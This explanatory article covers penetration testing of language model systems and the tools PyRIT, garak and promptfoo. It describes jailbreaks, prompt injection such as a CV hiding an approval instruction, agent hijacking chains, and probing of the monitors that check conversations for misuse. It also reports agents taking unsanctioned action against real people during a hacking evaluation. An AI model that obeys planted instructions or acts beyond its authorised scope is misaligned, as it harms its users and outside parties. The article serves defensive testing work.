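# Penetration testing of language model systems: methods, tools and the assurance they give

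## What a penetration test of a language model system examines

In a penetration test, testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how its protections fail. Organisations have commissioned such tests of their networks and websites for decades, and formal schemes for evaluating security products, such as the Common Criteria, also include penetration testing. More recently, testers have begun testing language model systems, which are products built around a model that reads and writes text, such as chatbots, email assistants and coding agents.

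The standard description of penetration testing comes from the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, and they usually look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. This description still applies to language model systems, but the target is different, and much of what can be concluded from a test depends on how the target works.

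### From tokens to a deployed system

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (a token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the size of this vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every entry as a candidate for the next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The process repeats, building the reply one token at a time.

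Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different sequences of only 20 tokens, so nobody will ever test a model by trying every possible input.

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To make a product, a developer adds other parts around it. System instructions, which users normally do not see, state the product's job and its limits. Filters check the input and output. A retrieval step fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the text the model reads. Tools let the output have effects, such as sending an email, running code or issuing a refund. If the system feeds the results of its tools back to the model and lets the model choose the next action, developers call the system an agent. The language model system is the model, all these parts and its interfaces. The target is the system that a tester attacks, in one stated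 version and configuration. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or hijacking, such as a filter, a limit on tools or training that makes the model refuse.

Testing only the model can miss attacks that pass through several parts of a system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack by Microsoft's testers. They learned which internal functions a product had, used planted instructions to make it write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. The script was dangerous only because the rest of the system made the functions reachable and ran the code.

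### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, if a homework tutor's developer has forbidden it to write finished essays, a pupil who words a request so that the tutor writes one anyway has jailbroken it.

In a prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party, who plants them in content that the model will read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the system, and the recruiter who uses it sees nothing odd.

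Jailbreaks and injections harm different people. The pupil got the answer they wanted, and the harm fell on the developer, whose rule failed. In serious cases a jailbreak also harms the public, since most jailbreak research concerns content that could harm outsiders. An injection harms a legitimate user such as the recruiter, whose own tool now works for somebody else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where jailbreaks go against the intent of the model's designer and injections go against the intent of the user, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files. NIST (2025) also notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the primary user is often the victim of an injection.

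Not everyone uses these terms this way. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the subject, complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and NIST classes some attacks by users as "direct prompt injection" and those by third parties as "indirect". For a tester, it is more useful to limit "prompt injection" to third-party attacks, because the set-ups differ. The tester acts as the user to attempt a jailbreak, but needs control of a document, web page or email to attempt an injection, plus an innocent task for the planted text to hijack.

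Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions and an untrusted document as one stream of tokens. Older software had a similar flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat the typed text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because they only ever predict the next token. Training a model to give the developer's instructions priority, or marking untrusted text as data, makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

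### Four activities that share a name

People say they have "tested" a model's security when they have done any of several quite different things.

The simplest test is a benchmark run, which sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and reports a score. Anyone can repeat it on a later version of the model and compare the scores. But a fixed set covers only harms that somebody has already thought of, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues keep benchmarking separate from their own work. To test whether a new model could persuade people to take risks, they connected it to speech software and built a working automated scam caller.

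An automated vulnerability scan searches for known weaknesses. On a network, the scanner compares the services it finds with a database of recorded flaws. On a language model system, it sends known attack inputs and flags the replies that look like failures. According to NIST, conventional scanners check only whether a weakness might exist, raise many false alarms and miss many weaknesses.

In a penetration test, the tester exploits a weakness to confirm it and then finds out what an attacker could achieve with it. For the recruitment system, a scan might report that the model sometimes follows hidden text. A penetration tester would use hidden text to put an unqualified candidate on the interview list. This work needs skilled people and is always partial. The US federal control on the subject, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, refers to determining resistance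 to attack within constraints of time, resources and skills.

A red-team exercise tests the whole organisation. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. According to the federal control text that ATO Pathways reproduces, the attackers may phone or email staff as well as attack the software. The exercise also examines how well the organisation defends itself.

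In AI, "red teaming" often means a person typing prompts into a chatbot. Some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to traditional cyber red teaming, according to *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) treats vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and red teaming as separate techniques for AI, but many authors do not. Much of what Microsoft's team calls red teaming would traditionally count as penetration testing, so readers have to go by what the testers did rather than the label.

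"AI penetration testing" can also mean using a language model to attack other software, for example when an agent looks for a way into a company's network. The target is then the network, so the test gives evidence about the network's defences or the model's hacking skill, but not about whether the model's own safeguards hold. Testers also commonly use one language model to write attacks on another. This fits both meanings, but it is still a test of a language model system because the target is one.

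### What the tester can see

Results also depend on the tester's access level. Nasr and colleagues define three.

- **White-box.** The attacker has complete knowledge of the model: its architecture, its parameters and its internal states. The attacker can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift any value inside the model or at its output.
- **Black-box with logits.** The attacker can send any input and receives the model's scores or probabilities for all possible tokens, but sees nothing of the interior.
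- **Black-box, generation only.** The attacker sees the finished output and no scores.

Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it. A customer of a commercial chatbot usually has generation-only access. Restricting access this way gives some protection, but NIST points out that attackers can develop an input on an open model and then use it against a closed one. The levels also describe access only to the model, so a tester may have every weight and still know nothing about other parts of the system, such as the filter in front of the model.

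At all three levels, Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that an attacker can break by running a GPU cluster for 24 hours provides no true security. This approach is standard in cryptography. A product's owner may reasonably also want to know what resources an attack would take, and NIST lists the sophistication an attacker would need among the things a penetration test can determine.

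### Attack success rate

The main result is usually the attack success rate, which has two forms that testers easily confuse. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of attack goals that the tester reached at least once, however many tries each one took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a rate per attempt, but published figures are generally rates per scenario, and the number of tries allowed for each goal varies between studies.

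Testers cannot work out the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds (the rate per scenario) from the success rate per attempt, or the reverse, without knowing how the successes are spread. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Suppose a test makes 20 attempts at each of ten scenarios. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success, the rate per attempt is about 20% and the expected rate per scenario is about 99%. If two scenarios succeed every time and the other eight never do, both rates are 20%, and further attempts will not raise the rate per scenario.

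Published comparisons of jailbreak methods have gone wrong by giving one method more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that credited its own method with 89% success and an older method with 31%. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the older one got a single response. At 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. In their own experiment on one small model, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak technique and repeated each request 50 times. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model, although the two teams used different scorers (the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded).

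The choice of rate depends on the attacker. The rate per scenario better describes an attacker who can try all day and needs to succeed only once. The rate per attempt indicates how many failures come before a success, which matters to defenders who monitor failures. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. A report is most informative when it gives both rates and the number of attempts.

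### Why the result is a rate at all

The same input to a language model may fail as an attack and then work a few minutes later, whereas a tester of ordinary software can often replay an attack and get the same result.

A model's replies to the same prompt vary partly by design. The decoder usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. One different token early in a reply can change everything after it. In an agent, it can lead to a different tool call and so a different outcome, as Hydari and Iqbal show.

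Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the top-scoring token, but outputs can still vary between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends partly on how many requests the hardware is processing together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, another user's request in the same batch can change which one is chosen. Changes to web pages and databases outside the model add further variation.

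In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how consistently models refuse the same request. The study put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each at four temperatures and with five random seeds, and a scorer model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero it still changed for 5% to 12%. Some of these changes come from the scorer's own inconsistency, and a change from refusal to partial answer counts the same as a change to full compliance. Among requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label), compared with 22% for hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall figure therefore probably overstates how much replies vary on the gravest requests, and models of this size may be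 a poor guide to the largest ones. Even so, the variation is large enough that trying each request once is a weak basis for calling a system safe.

The other reason is that a jailbreak exploits behaviour produced by billions of parameters that training adjusted together, so the developer has no single line of code to correct. With an SQL injection, the developer can find the line that builds the query, rewrite it, and confirm that the attack no longer works. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes. It finds that most arise from statistical learning and related design trade-offs and that many can be only partly patched, and it recommends test methods that allow for chance. After a developer retrains the model or adds a filter, the tester can measure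 the attack's success rate again to see whether it fell.

A language model system contains plenty of ordinary code as well as the model. If the software gives an email assistant no means of making payments while it reads messages from strangers, no wording in those messages can cause a payment, whatever the model writes. A tester can check the code for that permission and report a definite yes or no.

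## Planning a test: permission, scope, access and budget

Before the first attack, the testers and the system's owner agree in writing on what the team may do, to which system and for how long. This agreement, which NIST's 2008 testing guide calls the rules of engagement, lets the team work without asking for approval at every step. For a language model system, it also largely determines what the results mean, because nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the target's version, the testers' access level and the number of attempts.

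### Permission and the target

Permission has to come from somebody with authority over the system. It specifies the testers, the dates, the accounts they will use and the kinds of attack they may try. In many countries, a tester who gets in without permission has committed an offence, whatever their intention.

A test often needs permission from more than one organisation. A recruiter whose system reads CVs may rent the model from one company, run the software on a second company's cloud and send email through a third. The recruiter can give permission only for its own parts of the system. If the model's supplier has not agreed to the test, its staff may mistake the testers for criminals and close their account halfway through.

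Next, testers describe the target by recording the model and its version, the system instructions, the filters, the documents that retrieval can reach, and every tool with its permissions. Suppliers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so testers also record when they ran each attack. Without these records, nobody can tell later whether the product on sale is the one they attacked, or whether a fall in the success rate after a repair came from the repair or from an unnoticed update.

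### Assets and attackers

The owner then lists the assets to protect. For the recruiter, these include candidates' personal data and the integrity of the shortlist. Each asset gives the testers a goal with a yes-or-no result, such as getting an unqualified candidate an interview. Without these goals, testers tend to collect whatever bad output is easiest to produce.

The choice of goals can change the verdict on a system. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, described a model that took the speaker's team about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The speaker attributed the difference to developers' investment in protecting a small group of subjects. Testers who tried only the biological requests would have called the model robust, which would have misled a customer worried about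 some other harm.

The plan also states what the assumed attacker can reach, what they know, and how much time and money they have. For example, a job applicant cannot type into the recruiter's chat window but can write anything in a CV. Without this description, the owner can dismiss an awkward finding as unrealistic, and nobody can say whether the testers tried hard enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 generative AI products, several of which bear on planning a test. The team starts from what a system can do and where people use it, since the same model carries different risks when it helps a novelist than when it summarises patients' records. It does not assume a sophisticated attacker, because simple attacks such as handwritten prompts often work and real attackers seldom use gradient-based attacks. It also looks for conventional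 flaws that do not depend on the model. In one video-processing product, for example, an outdated component let an attacker make the server send requests to internal addresses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that automation lets testers test more widely. Their team built a tool called PyRIT for this, but people still have to judge replies that involve specialist knowledge or an unfamiliar culture. Harms such as biased output are common and hard to measure, partly because ordinary users can run into them without any attack. The team expects this work never to be finished, and aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

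After a year of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft's team added seven kinds of failure to a list from 2025 in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Two concern the supply of tools. A third party may hide instructions in a plugin's description, or abuse the protocol that connects agents to tools. An agent may also accept another agent's false claim to authority, obey instructions hidden in an image or on a screen, or pursue an attacker's goal that looks like part of its task. Data that an attacker introduces early in a session can bias later steps. Finally, an agent may reveal how its system works.

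Human approval, the step at which a person must confirm an agent's action, was the weakness the team exploited most consistently. Some reviewers approved requests out of fatigue. In other cases, the agent did serious harm through a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review. Several attacks began with outside content and led to results such as stolen data, without the user doing anything except starting the agent.

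Microsoft says testers need to follow whole tasks from start to finish to find such chains. The scope of a test should therefore include the people who approve actions and any memory the agent carries from one session to the next. The published summary ranks failures by frequency but gives no counts, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating how often agents fail.

### Access and query budget

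The owner needs to decide separately how much access to give testers to each part of the system. An owner might show the testers the system instructions and tool definitions but withhold the filter's code. Withholding information makes a test more realistic only if an attacker could not get it either. In many of the most damaging attacks that Microsoft describes, the testers first extracted details of the system's design, often just by asking for them. Hiding those details from a hired tester mostly uses up testing time. If the plan does not state the access level, a reader cannot tell whether an attack failed because the safeguards were strong or because the tester lacked information.

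The query budget is the number of attempts a tester may make against the target. The plan has to define an attempt, which could be one message, one conversation or one complete run of an agent, and set the number of attempts for each scenario. When testers leave this open, comparisons between methods become misleading, as in the case Chouldechova and colleagues found, where one method got 392 attempts and another got one.

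A team with a fixed number of attempts must choose between testing more scenarios and testing each one more thoroughly. Suppose it has 1,000 attempts, and every attempt in every scenario has an independent 1% chance of success. If the team tests ten scenarios 100 times each, it has a 63% chance of breaking any given one and will break about six. If it tests 100 scenarios ten times each, it will break about ten but miss about 90 that are just as weak. The second plan may suit an owner who wants a survey of what can go wrong, but an owner who must rely on one particular safeguard needs the first.

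### Stopping, reporting and retesting

Some stopping rules are for emergencies. Testers stop if they find real personal data, the attack starts to affect outsiders, or they see signs of a genuine intruder, and the plan lists whom to call.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models and that the institute changed its test procedures afterwards. Penetration testers also use agents to attack, and the target may itself be an agent with working tools. A written promise to stay within scope does little to restrain either one, so the team needs technical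 limits on what the agents can reach and a way to shut them down quickly. NIST has issued key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI.

The team also needs rules for when ordinary testing ends. It may stop at the first success in each scenario or continue until it has used the whole budget. Stopping early saves money and still shows that the attack is possible, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the attack works. The team should choose before it sees any results, because an owner who can end the test at any time can end it while the figures look good.

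The parties also agree on what the report will contain, who will receive it and how quickly the testers must report a serious flaw. A useful report describes the target, access, budget and scorer, and includes the attacks that failed. If the contract does not cover publication, the owner may release a flattering summary and keep the rest private.

After the developer makes repairs, the testers need to repeat the original attack and also test the weakness in other forms, because a developer can block the attack's exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Alhajjar and colleagues warn that some weaknesses persist from one model version to the next, which is a reason to retest after a model update even when nobody has reported a new flaw. If a repair only reduces an attack's success rate, for example from 40% to 3%, the owner has to decide whether monitoring or tighter limits on tools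 can deal with the remaining risk.

### Independent testers and what they are allowed to see

A developer's own team usually has the best access and the strongest reason to want a favorable result. Outside testers have less at stake, but they generally depend on the developer for access to the most advanced models.

Two government bodies do much of this work. One of them, UK AISI, has tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, and says it found dozens of vulnerabilities in its work with them on biological misuse. Every system it had tested by December 2025 could be bypassed in some way, although safeguards were improving, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive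 it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Its American counterpart is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. The centre evaluates models before and after release under agreements with developers, and in May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

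OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the released product. It found two conventional software vulnerabilities, which it at first thought useless because of other protections, and then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The full chain worked about half the time, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts were made. Under certain circumstances, the chain would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

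In May 2025, UK AISI began a project to find universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards and the system that bans accounts for them.

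The institute and OpenAI met about once a week while the institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some covered weaknesses in the monitors, and OpenAI used the jailbreaks in those reports to measure and improve the monitors. Others covered configuration problems that let harmful content in or out without any moderation, which the testers found by working through the whole product. By the end, in the institute's view, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This account is OpenAI's own, and a company chooses which projects to describe, but OpenAI does report specific failures in its products.

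Testers' access limits what they can conclude. Suppose a team attacks the same safeguards as UK AISI, but from an ordinary customer account, and OpenAI bans it before it finds a universal jailbreak. The team can report that the complete system stopped testers of its skill, but not whether the filters would have held, because the ban ended the test. UK AISI, with bans switched off, could continue until it found flaws in the filters and show that they existed. But it could not show that an outsider would have found them, and OpenAI says that some would have been much harder to find without the special access. The claim that a real attacker would probably have been banned is an inference from the number of flags, since nobody was banned in the test.

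Private firms also test language model systems, usually for companies that build products on somebody else's model. These customers can show the firm their own instructions, filters and tools, but cannot grant access to the weights of a model they only rent. Larger security companies have bought several AI security specialists: Check Point bought Lakera, F5 bought Calypso AI and Zscaler bought SPLX (OWASP, 2026). A firm that sells filters as well as tests has a commercial reason to find problems that a filter would solve, so a buyer should ask about this conflict of interest before signing.

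### Public guidance and legal duties

The most detailed public guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) explains what red teaming of generative AI covers and how it differs from conventional red teaming. A newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, version 1.0, sets out a method in eight phases. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists both, along with criteria for choosing a vendor. These criteria matter because AI testing has no equivalent of the accredited laboratories that carry out Common Criteria evaluations.

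NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases. Testers plan the engagement and agree on its rules, gather information about the target, and map every point where someone could influence it. They then attack, check whether a compromise can outlast one session or gain further powers, and measure the damage. In the last two phases, they report reproducible scores and turn each successful attack into a regression test for the developer to rerun whenever the system changes. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change.

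Two other publications help testers decide what to look for. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which has a 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026), lists the main risks. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS grew out of a 2020 threat matrix, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). It gives testers a shared vocabulary but does not set a pass mark or a number of attempts. MITRE keeps revising it, so testers should state in their report which version they used.

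NIST's material is more scattered. The 2008 guide covers the conduct of a test, and the 2025 taxonomy supplies terms for attacks on machine learning. NIST is also taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model's help adds to what a person can do. That draft covers a model's capabilities, not the safeguards around them that a penetration test examines. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability also covers capabilities. The White House completed it in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

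The law requires less than this guidance recommends. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its AI safety act and assess their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require no independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer could pass such a compliance audit without any penetration testing. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. That pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

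## Testing frameworks and how they run a test

A team planning 1,000 attempts needs software to send them, collect the replies and count the successes. Testers call such programs frameworks, or scanners if they mainly run ready-made attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists PyRIT, garak and promptfoo among the most widely adopted. Microsoft leads the development of PyRIT, and NVIDIA leads the development of garak. All three have a free, open-source version and consist of much the same parts.

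### One test case from start to finish

Suppose a school wants to buy a homework tutor whose developer has forbidden it to write finished essays. A tester has to find out whether pupils can get it to write one anyway.

The tester first sets up a connector, a piece of code that logs in to the tutor with a test account, sends a message and returns the reply. If the connector instead calls the underlying model directly, it skips the tutor's instructions and filters, so the results apply to a different target.

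The framework then takes a test case from its store of inputs. This one has a goal, to obtain a finished essay about the water cycle, and an opening message that asks for the essay. Another component can transform the message before the framework sends it. Here it translates the message into French, in case the developer checked the rule only in English.

A strategy determines each attempt. The simplest strategy sends each message only once. The strategy in this test allows up to five attempts, and after a failure it can repeat the message, transform it differently or reply to the tutor's response.

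The scorer in this test is a second language model that checks whether each reply contains a finished essay. The tutor responds to the first two messages with an outline and some advice, so the scorer marks both as failures. On the third attempt, the tutor writes the whole essay, the scorer marks a success, and the strategy stops.

Throughout, a log stores the messages, replies, verdicts and times. The strategy needs the log too, because it cannot continue a conversation without the earlier messages. At the end, the framework turns the log into a line like this:

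| Goal | Transformation | Attempts used | Result | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished essay on the water cycle | Translation into French | 3 of 5 | Success on attempt 3 | Model answering one yes-or-no question |

The attack succeeded in the only scenario tested and in one of three attempts. A small change to the set-up would have changed the reported result. With a limit of two attempts, the tutor would have passed. A scorer that only checked for refusals would have counted the first outline as a successful attack, because it was not a refusal.

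A reader needs to know how the tester set up the test. A sample PyRIT report from Microsoft gives the target's model and address and describes the scorer before listing the totals. The scorer combined a content filter with a model that checks for refusals.

The three frameworks have different names for these parts:

| Part | PyRIT | garak | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Target | Generator | Provider |
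| Test inputs | Dataset | Probe | Plugin, or the tester's own cases |
| Transformation | Converter | Buff | Strategy |
| Choice of next attempt | Attack | Probe | Strategy |
| Scorer | Scorer | Detector | Grader |
| Log | Memory | Report and hit log | Evaluation results |

### PyRIT

Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) for its own work. In 2021 the company had released Counterfit, a tool for attacking older kinds of machine learning system. Microsoft (2024) explains that the team started again because Counterfit did not suit generative AI, which works on different principles and is open to different attacks.

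PyRIT is modular, according to its documentation. A tester can use the same converter in many attacks, stack several converters, or replace the scorer without changing anything else. One attack can also have several targets, which lets the tester test for prompt injection. In Microsoft's example, the first target is a storage account where PyRIT leaves a document, and the second is the model that later reads it.

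Testers who do not want to write code can run a scenario, which is a package of goals, attacks and a scorer. Microsoft's *Scenarios* listed ten in June 2026, covering topics such as hateful content, malware, scams, leaks of confidential data and replies to users in a mental health crisis. Most also send each request unaltered as a baseline. Without one, a tester could credit a jailbreak technique with an answer the model would have given anyway.

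The default scenarios are small. The one for general harmful content takes at most four goals from each of seven datasets, or 28 in all, and the jailbreak scenario takes at most four goals in total. If an attack works on a fifth of such requests, trying it once on each of four random requests will find nothing about 41% of the time. The defaults are convenient for checking that the set-up works, but a tester who wants a usable estimate of the success rate has to raise them.

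Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a scenario that usually picks the technique that has worked best so far, sometimes tries a random one, and moves to the next goal after the first success. This saves attempts, but it makes the techniques hard to compare afterwards, since each has been tried on a different set of goals.

Much of the work stays with the tester. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, counts more than 53 datasets and 70 converters in PyRIT but describes it as a set of building blocks, not a pipeline. The post then builds the pipeline, including a rule for when a bad result should block a release. The tester also has to choose the model that writes the attacks and the model that scores them. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) points out that many models refuse to write attacks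 even for an authorised test, and that the quality of attacks and verdicts varies between models.

That evaluation, a joint project of the alliance and OWASP, found PyRIT strong at holding and recording long adversarial conversations. It was weaker at testing agents because it could judge what an agent wrote about using a tool but could not check whether the agent had used it. The evaluators probably tested an older version, since they kept their log in a type of database that PyRIT's documentation no longer lists.

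PyRIT has changed a lot since then. Version 1.0.0, released on July 24, 2026, has a new internal structure and some techniques taken from garak, according to *PyRIT*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Teams that upgrade have to convert their older scripts and stored results. By early December the latest release was 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes it as a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework in one package. It can connect to a complete application over the web or by operating a browser. Microsoft's red team still maintains it, with outside contributors.

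The best evidence that PyRIT is useful is that this team relies on it. The team automates routine tasks and uses the results to find risky areas that deserve more attention. People remain involved throughout. In Talk Python's podcast *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, two of the team's members explain that a person can edit prompts and decide the final scores. The team's success in finding flaws is therefore evidence about specialists working with PyRIT, and a company that runs the scanner overnight with its default settings should not expect the same results. Microsoft sells an automated testing service, built on PyRIT, that is closer to this unattended use as part of its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2025).

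### garak

A tester can get a first result from garak with much less preparation. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares garak to nmap, a program that network testers run early to see which services a machine exposes. Garak has more than 190 probes, each holding test inputs for one kind of weakness, such as leaking data, obeying injected instructions or inventing facts. Detectors look for signs of failure in the replies, and a harness runs the probes and detectors together.

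In garak, the confusingly named "generator" is the connection to the target, so called because the target generates the text. Dheekonda and colleagues describe generators as the part that creates test prompts, but probes do that.

Garak runs its standard set of probes unless the tester selects particular ones, and it reports how often the target passed each probe. This makes it easy to run the same scan on every new version of a product and notice if a score gets worse. The tester still has to decide which scores matter. A bank, for example, will care much more about a model that leaks customers' data than one that invents facts, though both fail probes. No standard probe tests for the school's rule about essays, so the tutor's tester would have to write a probe and a detector for it.

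Rubinlake's *Garak* recommends the tool as a baseline before release, alongside tests designed for the product, but describes the tool's scores as insufficient for a decision to ship. The review lists releases of version 0.15 in May 2026, 0.16 in August and 0.17 in September. NVIDIA has also put garak's probes into its NeMo Auditor product, which is in early access.

garak's scope has grown as well. Its 2024 description spoke of making a language model or dialogue system fail. NVIDIA now says it works on anything from a bare model to a full application with guardrails and tools, and combines fixed probes with some that adapt to the replies.

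### promptfoo

promptfoo serves developers who want to test a language model application in the same way as the rest of their software. The developer writes a configuration file that names the application, the test cases and the way to grade the replies. Plugins can generate attacks to add to the developer's own cases. Dheekonda and colleagues describe the emphasis as reproducible tests driven by configuration. Because the tests are in a text file, a team can store them with the program's code and see who changed them. What promptfoo tests depends on that file, so "we ran promptfoo" says little about which attacks the target faced.

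Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, report that promptfoo's free tier allows 10,000 probes a month, which a test of 100 scenarios with 100 attempts each would use up. They also report that promptfoo has changed ownership, without naming the new owner, and advise buyers to consider whether the tool is still neutral. Neutrality would matter most if the new owner also sold models or safeguards that promptfoo tests.

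Most frameworks reportedly let the tester describe the target only in a short statement of the goal. The resulting attacks would suit any general assistant and miss what is particular to a product, such as its tools, documents and business rules.

The tester tells Giskard's scanner whom an agent serves, what it may do and what it must refuse, and the scanner derives its test cases from that description, as Giskard's *How the Scan Works* explains. A vague description will therefore give vague tests. Some of the scanner's generators use a model to invent attacks, others replay a stored set, and another model judges every finished conversation. Giskard's *Scan API* warns that a low limit on the total number of cases leaves some types of attack with none.

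### Running the tools unattended

Companies increasingly want tests to run automatically, for example every night or before each release. Noumi and colleagues tried to build a system for this, called Inspectra, in which a language model controls the testing tools. They assessed ten candidate tools, of which only PyRIT and promptfoo test language models. The other eight include scanners for source code, websites and networks.

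They scored each tool from 0 to 4 on four kinds of difficulty: the engineering needed to connect it, the approvals and credentials it requires, the legal permission it needs, and its upkeep. They averaged the four scores to get the tool's overall friction. Two scanners that search source code for flaws and passwords had the lowest average, 0.5. promptfoo scored 1.75, mostly because of the approvals. PyRIT scored 2.0, tied with two others for the worst score. It needed no special approvals, but got 3 for engineering and the maximum of 4 for upkeep because its log format and scorers kept changing between releases.

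These scores are the team's own judgement, and the newest PyRIT version they name is 0.14. Version 1.0.0 may have made maintenance easier, but anyone who had built on older versions first had to convert their code, which is the kind of work the score measures.

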